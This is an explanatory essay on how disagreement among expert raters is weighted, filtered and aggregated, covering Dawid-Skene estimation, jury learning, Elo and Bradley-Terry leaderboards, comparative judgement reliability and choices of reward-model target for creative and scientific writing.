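Some raters are careless, so it seems wasteful to give every rater's vote equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where clinicians may record different answers to a question about a patient that has one true answer. A common version of the method starts by treating the majority vote on each item as the right answer. It then estimates how often each rater departs from these answers, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

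If two answers are equally common and a rater is equally accurate on both, the rater's vote gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the rater's estimated accuracy. A rater who guesses by tossing a coin has a *p* of 0.5, so their vote gets a weight of zero.

The method works less well when raters belong to camps, because it treats the smaller camp's taste as a high error rate. Suppose three of five editors favour dialogue and two favour open conflict. The majority vote usually follows the dialogue camp, so its members appear more accurate. If the method estimates their accuracy at 90% and that of the other two at 60%, each vote gets a weight of about 2.2 or 0.4 respectively. Now suppose that, on one pair of stories, an editor from the dialogue camp joins the other two in voting against the dialogue story. An ordinary vote would reject it by three to two, but the weighted vote chooses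 it, because its two supporters have a combined weight of 4.4 and its three opponents only 3.0.

A laboratory can avoid this circularity by estimating each editor's accuracy on questions with known answers, such as whether a story contradicts itself, but it would then be weighting editors by how carefully they read. This doesn't settle whether careful readers also deserve more weight on matters of taste, though Hume would have said they do.

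### How filtering creates agreement

Selecting raters by agreement is a cruder form of the same idea. After its 36 writing experts had scored the machine-written texts, the *RAVEL* team had the five who agreed most with the others recheck all the annotations it planned to release. This may catch careless mistakes, but it can also remove a minority's judgements.

In a hypothetical panel of 36 editors, 22 belong to the dialogue camp and 14 to the other. When the camps disagree about a pair of stories, each editor in the larger camp agrees with 21 of the 35 others (60%), while each editor in the smaller camp agrees with only 13 (37%). The five editors who agree most with the rest therefore all come from the larger camp. If those five recheck the data and correct whatever looks wrong to them, the corrected data can show a unanimous verdict even though the panel split 22 to 14.

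On these contested pairs, an editor who tossed a coin would agree with the other editors half the time, more often than a committed member of the smaller camp would. The coin-tosser would do worse than that member on pairs where the camps agree, so an agreement filter applied to all the data would usually catch the coin-tosser. But the more contested pairs a dataset contains, the harder it is to tell carelessness from minority taste by agreement alone.

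A retest is better at separating a rater who tosses a coin from one who belongs to the smaller camp, because the coin-tosser would repeat only half of their own choices, while the other rater would repeat nearly all of theirs. The wine competition that planned to drop inconsistent judges was closer to this approach.

Discarding contested items has a similar effect. If editors are unanimous on half the pairs and divided 60% to 40% on the rest, two random editors agree 76% of the time. Removing the divided pairs raises agreement to 100%, although no editor has changed their mind. The remaining pairs may be useful for training a model on the preferences editors share, but they can't be used to test how well the model handles the choices that divide them.

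### Jury learning

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues propose that developers state openly whose votes count. They demonstrate the idea on offensive online comments, using ratings by members of the public rather than experts. Their model predicts how each rater would score a new comment. The developer sets the makeup of a jury of, for example, twelve people by characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation. The program draws raters who fit, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median, so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

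The dataset had 107,620 comments with five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model that predicted the same rating from every rater of a comment was off by 0.90 points on average. Information about raters' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and information about the individual raters reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from differences between raters that group membership did not capture.

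Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these reversed 13.6% of the standard model's decisions. Two random raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2% for other comments. The 13.6% may overstate the effect of choosing a jury, because the comparison also changed the model. Even when the group of raters stayed the same, the new model predicted their average more accurately than the standard one.

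One objection to jury learning is that it only moves the dispute, because editors who disagreed about which story was better will now disagree about how many seats each camp should have. Gordon and colleagues accept much of this, and acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or seat harmful jurors, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They don't settle who should choose the jury, though they suggest involving the people it affects. They also recommend publishing its composition so that outsiders can challenge it, much as lawyers in American courts can object to the removal of a juror.

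The objection is sound, but it also applies to ordinary datasets. The standard model had a jury too, which consisted of whoever had labelled the data and was 74% White. Nobody had chosen that proportion as right for moderating comments. Stating a jury's composition at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

The program can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. If the dialogue camp has seven of twelve seats and each camp votes as a block, moving two seats to the other camp reverses the verdict. No such change would reverse a unanimous verdict. A laboratory can use this search to learn which verdicts depend on its choice of jury, even if it can't learn which jury is right.

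Gordon and colleagues suggest that an amateur poster designer could use juries that represent different design sensibilities or artistic schools, but they did not test this. Using such juries would require knowing each expert's school and predicting their choices well. The toxicity dataset had 17,280 raters to learn from, whereas *DesignPref* had 20. With so few experts, a laboratory would do better to ask a real panel and publish who sat on it and how each voted.

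## What pairwise comparison and Elo scores do to disagreement

Asking experts to compare works instead of scoring them removes disagreement about how strictly to mark, because a harsh editor is equally harsh on both stories. It does not remove lasting differences in what editors value. An editor who loves dialogue will choose the story with better dialogue for the same reason they would have given it a higher score.

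The gain is often small. In the earlier example of a score with four parts, removing the 10 units of severity raises shared quality from 40% of the variance to 44% (40/90). The variances estimated for the 2014 NeurIPS reviews imply a similar rise, from 46% to 50%.

### From votes to Elo scores

To turn votes on many pairs into a ranking, the Bradley-Terry model gives each item *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and assumes that

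chance that i beats j = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. An Elo score is 400 log₁₀(s) plus a constant, so only the gaps between scores have a meaning. If one item beats another with probability *p*, the gap between them is

400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

| Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 70 |
| 75% | 191 |
| 90% | 382 |

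Arpad Elo developed his rating system for chess, where a player's rating changes after every game. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) sets out the calculation. The system predicts each player's chance of winning from the gap in ratings, then changes each rating by a multiple of the result minus the prediction, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A player with a predicted chance of 60% gains 0.4 units for a win and loses 0.6 for a loss, so the gains and losses balance if that player wins 60% of the time. On a leaderboard of AI models, the models are the players and each vote is a game.

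### The same gap for doubt and for division

Suppose stories by model X beat stories by model Y in 60% of votes, which puts X 70 Elo points ahead. Each judge might have a 60% chance of choosing X every time, or 60% of the judges might always choose X while the other 40% always choose Y. The Elo gap is the same in both cases.

If each vote comes from a new judge, collecting more votes does not show whether the judges waver or belong to camps, because the uncertainty about the win rate is the same in both cases.

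| Votes | 95% interval for the win rate | 95% interval for the Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 3 to 144 |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | 49 to 93 |
| 10,000 | 59% to 61% | 64 to 77 |

Suppose X beats Y in 60% of 10,000 votes. X's lead on the leaderboard would have the same narrow confidence interval whether every judge picks X 60% of the time or 60% of the judges always pick X and the rest always pick Y. In the first case X is slightly better for every judge, but in the second 40% of them would be worse off with X. Asking the judges to vote again would distinguish the two cases, because judges who waver would repeat only 52% of their choices, while those with fixed preferences would repeat all of them.

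The intervals can also be far too narrow if the same judges vote many times. Suppose ten judges cast 100 votes each. If they belong to camps, their 1,000 votes contain only ten independent opinions about X and Y, and the standard error of the win rate is about 15 percentage points. A formula that ignores who cast each vote would give 1.5 percentage points.

### Cycles and the Borda count

With three or more items, a ranking can hide the judges' individual preferences as well as the size of a minority. Suppose three judges rank three stories as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each story wins three of its six comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same strength. It would do the same for three stories of identical quality, even though each judge here has a definite order of preference.

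Now suppose three judges rank the stories A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Each judge compares every pair once.

| Story | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| B | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 2 of 10 |

A beats each rival by a majority, but B wins the most comparisons. When we fit the Bradley-Terry model to these votes, B comes first, 53 Elo points ahead of A, and C comes last, 216 points behind A. The model predicts that B would beat A 58% of the time, although B won only 40% of their comparisons. B owes its lead to its unanimous win over C. If the laboratory had left C out, A would have led B by 70 points.

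B could be the right winner, since every judge puts it first or second, while two judges put A last. If those two hate A and the other three barely prefer it to B, B is better on average, but if the three love A and the two hardly care, A is better. We can't tell which is true from the votes, because they record the order of the judges' preferences but not their strength.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that standard training on pairwise preferences puts items in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that ranks each item by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited votes, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give any item any score.

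The theorem holds because the best-fitting strengths have to reproduce each item's total number of wins. When all pairs are equally common, a stronger item has a higher predicted total, so the order of the strengths must match the order of the totals. This result applies to reward models as well as leaderboards. A second model trained to raise the reward will move towards outputs like B, even if most of the experts would choose A over B.

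The Borda count also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the three judges who favour A falsely rank B last, B's total drops from seven wins to four and A comes first with six. This matters less for hired editors than for voters with a stake in the result, such as employees of a company whose model is on the leaderboard.

### What comparisons cannot recover

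The experimental story from the previous section has a lower average score than its conventional rival, yet it wins 60% of their comparisons and so leads by 70 Elo points. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from such votes, no matter how many votes there are. They also showed that the order can be recovered if editors' departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every story. The risk of a wrong order is therefore greatest when some stories divide editors much more than others do.

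Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction a method can lose in this way. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any choice could achieve to the average satisfaction the method's choice achieves. In their model, each person gives every item a value between 0 and 1. Votes are partly random, and people with a strong preference vote for their favourite more reliably than people with a weak one.

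Votes contain some information about how strongly people feel, but they understate the strongest feelings. In the model, β controls how reliably people vote for what they prefer. At β = 5, a person who values one item 0.5 higher than another chooses it 92% of the time, and doubling the difference to 1 raises this only to 99%. A small group that cares a great deal about an item can therefore have little effect on its win rate.

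At the same setting, the paper's formulas imply that no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 if each person votes once and there are many items. The Bradley-Terry ranking has a worse guarantee, between 2.5 and 6.4. An alternative called maximal lotteries achieves the 2.5 limit. It picks items at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half the votes against its picks. With the five judges above, it would always choose A, and in the three-way cycle it would give each story a one-in-three chance.

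These are worst cases, and the typical loss could be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up, co-authored by Haghtalab, whose title describes this kind of training as "a decent utilitarian aligner". According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Shirali and colleagues showed that fitting one model to everyone's votes differs from averaging individual choice probabilities by a term that depends on how widely preferences are spread.

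### When the model does not fit the votes

Tang and colleagues tested whether real results follow the Bradley-Terry model, using seven sets of game results and about 1.5 million votes on 129 language models from LM Arena. They added information that should not improve predictions if the model is correct. Predictions improved in all eight datasets, by more than chance could plausibly explain.

The Elo method still predicted results well. The researchers measured prediction error with a score where lower is better and always predicting 50% gets 0.693. On the LM Arena votes, Elo scored 0.6607, while a method that tracked every pair of models separately scored 0.6619. The pair-by-pair method can represent cycles, but it needs more votes because it has far more quantities to estimate.

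Neither result shows whether the voters agree. Disagreement between camps violates the Bradley-Terry model if it produces a cycle, but a 60% to 40% split over a single pair fits the model perfectly. A leaderboard can therefore pass a test of fit and predict the next vote as well as possible while a large minority rejects its ranking. The log losses on LM Arena are also close to 0.693, the value for a coin toss, so individual votes there are hard to predict from the models' identities. The variety of users and prompts may be part of the reason.

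The choice of pairs also affects the ranking. Tang and colleagues proved that with uniform pairing and enough results, Elo ranks players by their average win rate. With uneven pairing, it can rank two players incorrectly even when one does better than the other against every opponent. In the five-judge example, A and B tie if the laboratory shows B against C a third as often as each of the other pairs. If it shows B against C less often than that, A moves into first place even though the judges' preferences are the same.

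LM Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz and colleagues warn that, under some patterns of pairing, there is no upper limit on how far the top-ranked model can fall below the best available model in average satisfaction. They do not show that this has happened on LM Arena.

### Reliable scales in school assessment

Education researchers have studied similar problems in comparative judgement, where assessors compare pairs of students' work and a program fits the Bradley-Terry model to their choices. Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues combined 49 such assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* and found that a reliability of 0.70 took at least ten comparisons for each piece of work. Experts and students' peers were more likely than novices to reach a point where further comparisons added little.

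The usual guidance from this research is 26 to 37 comparisons per piece for a reliability of 0.90, according to *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* by RM Compare, which sells comparative judgement software. RM Compare says newer research allows fewer. At 30 comparisons per essay, 100 essays take 1,500 judgements, since each judgement covers two essays. Comparing every possible pair once would take 4,950.

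These figures describe the scale that the assessors produce together. The usual measure, scale separation reliability, is the share of variance in the estimated strengths that is not estimation error:

reliability = (variance of the estimates − average error variance) / variance of the estimates

More comparisons reduce the error, so reliability approaches 1 even if the assessors often disagree. Suppose the essays' strengths follow a bell curve, the pairs are random and the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model. If 30 comparisons per essay give a reliability of 0.90, two assessors shown the same pair will agree about 70% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.4. With 300 comparisons per essay, reliability rises to 0.99, but the assessors still agree on about 70% of pairs.

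Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe another widely used measure, split-halves reliability, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. Researchers divide the assessors at random into two groups, build a scale from each group's votes and correlate the two scales. This checks more directly whether another group would reach the same result. But two large random groups will contain about the same mix of camps, so their scales will match even if the assessors are divided.

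*On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that scale separation reliability can also be too high when assessors judge by different standards. One likely reason, as with the ten judges above, is that the formula treats each vote as new evidence, even if it repeats a preference the assessor has already shown.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

To save effort, some programs pair works that earlier votes placed close together. This is efficient if the earlier votes are right, but it can also keep early mistakes from being corrected. Suppose all the essays in a set are equally good and the assessors choose at random. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the program then pairs them mostly with other lucky essays. They win about half of these comparisons, which seems to confirm that they belong near the top. Under random pairing, they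 would also be compared with unlucky essays and still win only about half the time, so their early lead would shrink.

Adaptive pairing can spread the estimates too widely, and the reliability formula counts the extra spread as real differences between essays. Bramley showed this effect in simulations. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) then examined it with real judgements of English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. They compared adaptive with non-adaptive pairing. To check how much extra spread there was, they used a subset of essays in which assessors compared every pair.

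*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that, in response to the criticism, Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. It adds that Swiss tournaments, which pair items with similar records, can also greatly increase the bias. *Rubric Curriculum RL* suggests such tournaments as a way to rank a model's outputs during training with less compute. A laboratory that used them should not take a high reliability figure as evidence that the ranking is right.

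### Leaderboards for writing and design

Disagreement between experts limits how large an Elo gap can get. As calculated earlier, a model whose designs the majority always preferred would get about 70% of the votes of the 20 designers in *DesignPref*, which puts it only about 143 points ahead of its rival. For readers who agree on 84% of pairs, as the writing-programme readers did on one set of passages, the corresponding lead is between 288 and 406 points. A gap of 140 points could therefore be about the largest possible on a design leaderboard but only a modest lead on a writing one.

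*Rubric Curriculum RL* shows how much a writing score can depend on the judge. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write better fiction and tested it on Creative Writing Bench v3, a public benchmark. Three larger models each judged the results separately. The benchmark calculates Elo scores with a chess-style system that also accounts for how clearly one text beat another. The win rate against the original model comes from a separate set of comparisons. The final column is calculated from that win rate and is not a result from the paper.

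| Judge | Change in rubric score (out of 100) | Published Elo gain | Win rate against original | Elo gap implied by win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +4.7 | 577 | 69.3% | 141 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | −0.8 | 105 | 59.2% | 65 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +6.9 | 524 | 65.4% | 111 |

The paper warns that the Elo scores are not comparable across judges. They also can't be converted into win rates with the usual formula. With a 577-point lead, the trained model would normally win 97% of comparisons, but it won 69%. Claude gave the trained model's stories slightly lower rubric scores than the original model's, yet preferred them in most comparisons, so even a single judge's verdict depended on whether it was scoring stories against a rubric or comparing them.

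Elo scores and direct comparisons can also rank models differently. The researchers repeated the training with the rubric's criteria in three random orders. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, one version reached the highest Elo score, 1638, but won only 51.4% of its direct comparisons with the original model. Another had an Elo score of 1421 and won 72.1%. The benchmark's Elo scores also depend on comparisons with other models and the size of each win, and the published figures don't show which of these caused the reversal. Direct comparisons with the original model are a better test of whether training improved it.

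The paper's other Elo scores, from a second benchmark called FictionBench, are easier to interpret. FictionBench compares only two models at a time, so its Elo gap is another way of writing the win rate. The trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, which gives the published gap of 181 points.

FictionBench uses 20 prompts and two stories from each model per prompt, making 40 pairs. GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, for 280 votes in total. FictionBench explains that the repetition averages out random variation in the judge's answers but cannot remove disagreement caused by real ambiguity about which story is better. Seven votes give a better estimate of which story GPT-5.2 tends to favor when its answers vary, but they would only repeat a consistent preference, such as one for stories with more dialogue.

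The repeated votes also make the result look more certain than it is. If all 280 votes were independent, the 95% interval for the 181-point gap would run from about 137 to 231. If GPT-5.2 gave nearly the same answer each time, the votes would amount to only about 40 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 73 to 338. The right interval is probably between these two in width, but it could be wider than both if stories written for the same prompt tend to win or lose together.

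The study's three human annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, equivalent to a 151-point Elo lead. On 29% of the pairs, one annotator disagreed with the other two. An Elo score would not show these disagreements, but a study could easily report them beside it. Seven editors who each judged the 40 FictionBench pairs once would produce 280 votes, as many as GPT-5.2 produced, and their votes would also show which pairs they disagreed on.

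## What a reward model can be trained to predict when experts diverge

When experts disagree, a laboratory still has to choose a reward target, the quantity its reward model learns to predict. This choice determines how training handles the disagreement. The target can be the majority or mean verdict, the full split of votes, the verdicts of one expert or camp, or only the verdicts that experts share. Instead of collecting new verdicts, the laboratory can also train the model on experts' edits or on records of what editors, reviewers and readers chose in the past.

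### One contested pair

Suppose 60% of a large pool of editors prefer story A for its dialogue, and 40% prefer story B because it leaves its conflict open. A reward model scores both stories, and under the Bradley-Terry model the predicted chance that A wins depends only on the gap between the scores:

predicted chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Each training step moves the gap in proportion to

label − predicted chance

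The label is 1 if the recorded winner is A, 0 if it is B, and 0.6 if the laboratory records the split instead of a winner. The table starts with equal scores, where the predicted chance is 50%.

| Target | Label | First push on the gap | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict | 1 | +0.5 | Never |
| Split of votes | 0.6 | +0.1 | At a gap of 0.41 |
| One editor who favours dialogue | 1 | +0.5 | Never |
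| One editor who favours open conflict | 0 | −0.5 | Never |
| Only pairs on which editors agree | None | 0 | No push |

If 60% of experts prefer one response, a majority label records that the other is never preferred. No gap between the two rewards is large enough to fit that label exactly, so the gap grows until training ends or other pairs limit it. Training on the mean of the votes sets the target at 0.6 instead. For a single pair, this is the same as training on the full split, and the two targets differ only when experts give scores.

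Training on each vote separately has the same average effect as training on the split. If six votes in ten push the model by +0.5 and four push it by −0.5, the average push is +0.1. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) sets out this equivalence for classifiers in general. Labels drawn at random from the annotators' votes have the same expected objective as labels that record the whole split, although the individual training steps differ. A laboratory can therefore teach a model a 60% preference with one vote per pair, if it has many similar pairs and enough different voters.

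Even if a reward model correctly predicts that 60% of experts prefer story A to story B, a model trained on that reward may not serve both camps. Laboratories usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original wrote stories like A and like B equally often, then under the standard formula for the best trade-off, the odds that a new story resembles A are 1.5^(1/β) to 1, where β is the weight of the penalty. The share of new stories resembling A is therefore 60% when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.1.

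### The majority or mean verdict

A model trained on majority verdicts learns to predict what most of the panel would choose. This works well if the disagreement is only noise. When groups of editors have different tastes, training favours work that suits the largest group. Majority labels also omit how divided the panel was, so a pair that split the editors 60–40 gets the same label as a pair on which they all agreed.

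*Diverging Preferences* (2024) studied HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two datasets in which several people judged the same chatbot answers. It found that reward models that gave each answer a single value treated pairs that divided people much like pairs on which people agreed. A developer who saw only these values could not tell which preferences were widely shared.

A model trained on mean scores favours work that few people dislike. In the example from the section on panels, it would favour the conventional story, which everyone scored 7, over the experimental one, which 60% of editors scored 9 and 40% scored 3. Training on pooled votes can have a similar effect because it ranks works by the Borda count, which can put a widely acceptable story above the majority's favourite.

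### The full split of verdicts

A reward model can preserve disagreement among experts by predicting a distribution of scores for each work. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts such models into three kinds. Some predict a mean and a variance, some predict a probability for each point on a scale, and some combine several separate reward models.

*Diverging Preferences* tested models of the first two kinds, and all were good at identifying answers that divided people. A new way of training the mean-and-variance model made it better at this and at predicting which answer people preferred. The models that predicted a probability for each of five scale points were even better at identifying divisive answers.

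The experimental story shows why a mean and a variance may not be enough. Its scores have a mean of 6.6 and a standard deviation of 2.9, and a bell curve with those values puts 39% of its probability between 5 and 8, where no editor scored it. A model that predicts a probability for each scale point can put 60% on 9 and 40% on 3.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that in two datasets with repeated annotations, verdicts tended to form clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering slightly around a mean. The paper's reward model also predicted distributions with several peaks more often for examples that divided people more. Only retesting the same raters could show whether such clusters reflect lasting differences between them.

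Pairwise votes alone don't show how widely editors' scores vary. Suppose the scores for each story follow a bell curve. Story A wins 60% of votes against story B if its mean score is 0.25 higher and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, but also if its mean is 2.5 higher and the standard deviation is 10. The votes on this pair also don't show which story divides editors more. To address this, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds a coarse quality label to each answer, such as good, normal or bad. Existing preference data lack these labels, so the researchers obtained them from other reward models or from a language model. The estimate of how much people disagree therefore depends partly on labels that models produced.

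A developer also has to reduce a spread of scores to a single number before using it to train a writing model. This again means choosing between the mean and the majority. A cautious developer might instead subtract one standard deviation from the mean, which would give the experimental story only 3.7. The developer still has to choose a rule after predicting the whole spread, but can see the drawbacks of each.

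*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a set of reward functions instead of producing a single score. The share of functions that prefer A is fitted to match the share of people who prefer A, so if 60% of people prefer A to B, six of ten functions would favour A and four would favour B. A separate language model is then trained on each function. The method doesn't need a list of groups or a record of who cast each vote.

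Without a record of who cast each vote, a developer can't distinguish between very different camps that produce the same splits. If two pairs of stories each divide editors 60–40, the same 40% may have dissented both times, or two separate groups, each 40% of the pool, may have dissented once each. The developer would need a different set of models in each case, which is a good reason to keep that record.

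### One expert or one camp

A reward model can be trained to predict one expert's next verdict. It will then favour whatever that expert values, and the expert's own consistency limits how accurate it can be. The model also learns the expert's mistakes and prejudices, and it has far fewer verdicts to learn from. Training on the shared verdicts of a camp of experts with similar taste provides more data, but only if the laboratory can identify the camp.

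*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* compares personal and pooled information. Experts with at least five years' experience in their fields gave about 3,100 scores to 307 product ideas that language-model systems had developed from patents. Their agreement on exact scores was often near zero. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.28 for the technical validity of ideas in materials chemistry, though it reached 0.48 for the market size of ideas in language technology.

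The researchers asked language models to predict an expert's score for an idea. Models shown up to nine of that expert's other scores were usually more accurate than models shown other experts' scores, and the advantage was larger for bigger models. When the models had only the written rubric, their agreement with the experts was near zero for many qualities, so the models could not learn from the rubric how the experts used the scale.

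Strictness may explain part of the personal models' advantage. The experts' average scores differed widely, and a few examples can teach a model that an expert rarely gives top marks without teaching it which ideas the expert likes. The advantage also appeared on a coarser test of selection, which should depend less on strictness. For technical validity, the personal models scored 0.714 on this test and the others scored 0.594, but for specificity the gap was smaller, at 0.780 to 0.747.

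The comparison is also narrower than the word "aggregate" suggests, because the aggregate model was not given scores from the expert it had to predict, and a true pooled target would include them. The researchers conclude that individual experts are internally consistent, but a model's success with an expert's past scores is indirect evidence of that. In Lin and colleagues' retest with similar business proposals, most scores changed.

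In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used personal targets to train models that write research ideas. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 machine-written ideas, five for each of 400 real requests. Three language models also scored the ideas. For each of these five raters, the team trained a reward model on 320 requests and tested it on the other 80. The table gives the share of idea pairs that each reward model put in the same order as the researcher, excluding pairs the researcher rated equally.

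| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Match with PhD 1 | Match with PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other PhD researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| One of the three language models | 54.4% to 67.1% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Each researcher's choices were almost as easy to predict from the other's ratings as from their own. The other researcher's ratings gave 93% of the possible improvement over the 50% expected from guessing for PhD 1, and 82% for PhD 2. Language models' ratings were a much poorer substitute, but the reward models trained on them also received a literature review as input, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

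Two raters provide little evidence of how much experts' tastes generally overlap. Another pair might have almost no taste in common, and more ratings from the same two people could not show which pair is typical. Leaving out equally rated ideas also removes some of the close calls, where differences in taste might matter most.

Gu and colleagues then trained an idea-writing model for each rater. PhD 1 preferred their own model's idea to one by GPT-4.1, an older general-purpose model, in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did in 17 of 30. Either result could easily be chance. Only the language-model raters compared a model trained for them with one trained for someone else, so it is unknown whether either person would notice the difference.

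The reward also included penalties for general faults, such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out. The team tested the parts of the reward by removing them one at a time from the version trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters. Terra preferred the full version to one without the penalties in 69 of 76 pairs, and to one without its personal reward in 51 of 76. For this rater, at least, avoiding general faults mattered more than matching personal taste.

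In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons. Their system scores each research proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty and generality. It starts with a general model of how these criteria combine into a preference, then uses the researcher's own choices to adjust the weights and add rules for particular circumstances.

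Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each supplied 15 comparisons for learning and 10 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if it held in both orders of presentation, and comparisons counted for more when the researcher felt confident about them. The general model alone scored 0.680. Adjusting the weights gave 0.679, and adding personal rules gave 0.693. With 70 test comparisons, the gain from personal rules equals about one correct prediction.

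Fan and colleagues compared their full system with eight other methods that used the same choices. The best of the eight scored 0.642. The general model beat all of them without any personal information, so most of the full system's lead comes from better shared knowledge. Personal choices helped more when the starting point was weaker. A version built on a smaller language model rose from 0.538 to 0.648 after 13 comparisons, then fell to 0.613 after 15.

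The researchers emphasise the variation between individuals, and describe two people who made opposite choices on the same pairs of proposals. Lasting differences in taste could produce such cases, but so could both people being unsure. The general model learned from the combined verdicts of several language models that had access to evidence from after the proposals, such as citations, so it doesn't represent a human consensus.

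In *DesignPref*, too, personal models only slightly outperformed the pooled one. These small gains don't prove that experts' tastes are nearly the same, because a model can miss a real difference if it has too few examples of it or cannot detect the feature the experts disagree about.

### Only the verdicts experts share

A laboratory can also discard contested items and train only on the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, describes a pipeline that assigns three annotators to each pair and drops every pair with less than 70% agreement. If the laboratory knew that editors split 60–40 over A and B, it would drop the pair, and neither camp would influence the score.

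With three annotators, however, the rule can't reliably separate contested pairs from settled ones. Agreement is either 67% or 100%, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. Three editors drawn from the pool would all agree about A and B 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and in 23% of those cases they would all choose B. The rule would also discard 27% of the pairs on which 90% of all editors agree.

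A reward model trained only on items that experts agree about favours stories that avoid faults everyone recognises, such as a plot that contradicts itself. This helps improve a weak model, but it helps less once all the candidate stories are competent, because experts mostly disagree about which of those is better, and the training data leaves out such disagreements.

If a laboratory discards a contested pair of stories, the reward model will still give the two stories different scores, based on what it learned from other pairs. If experts usually preferred the story with more dialogue in the pairs they agreed on, the model may score the contested story with more dialogue much higher, even though the laboratory meant to leave the question open. The laboratory should therefore check the trained model's scores on the pairs it discarded.

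### Expert edits

When an editor revises a story, the laboratory can train a reward model to prefer the revised version. Training on edits favours removing specific faults. The edit-trained writing model described earlier was good at choosing among revisions of the same draft.

As with the designers' revised screens, the data contain no comparison between two editors' revisions of the same draft. The reward model will still rank the two revisions, using patterns from other edits. If editors generally shorten drafts, for example, it may score the shorter revision higher.

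Edits also show a direction of improvement without showing where to stop. If editors cut padding from every draft, a reward model trained on their edits can learn that shorter is better, and a writing model trained with that reward model may then cut material the story needs. Including some comparisons in which an editor rejects a revision for going too far would teach the reward model where to stop.

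### Records of past selection

Citations, prizes and publication decisions supply far more judgements than a laboratory could buy. A model trained on them predicts what a community selected, whatever the community's reasons. For example, a model could predict the rank of the management journals described earlier partly from the topics they publish.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and they use future citations as the standard of success. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs, matched by field and time of publication, in which one paper had received significantly more citations. They then trained language models to pick that paper from the titles and abstracts.

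The best trained model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on pairs of papers published in 2025, after the training period, and improved on pairs that reviewers at the ICLR conference had scored differently. To test whether it relied on famous authors or popular subjects, the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic and, separately, papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved the two models they checked by 8.3 to 11.8 points.

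The controls make it less likely that the model is merely recognising authors or broad topics, but citations still don't measure quality. In one published example, the model has to pick which of two papers has more citations. It picks a paper on an optimisation method, partly because such methods stay relevant for longer and partly because of "citation momentum". This may be a good forecast, but someone could make the same forecast and still find the other paper more interesting.

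Tong and colleagues cite Hume's idea of a joint verdict of qualified judges to support treating taste as a community standard. But a citation isn't always a judgment of quality, since researchers also cite papers for a standard method or dataset, and early citations bring a paper to more readers' attention. Among papers accepted at NeurIPS, review scores barely correlated with later citations, so reviewers and citing authors may often reward different things.

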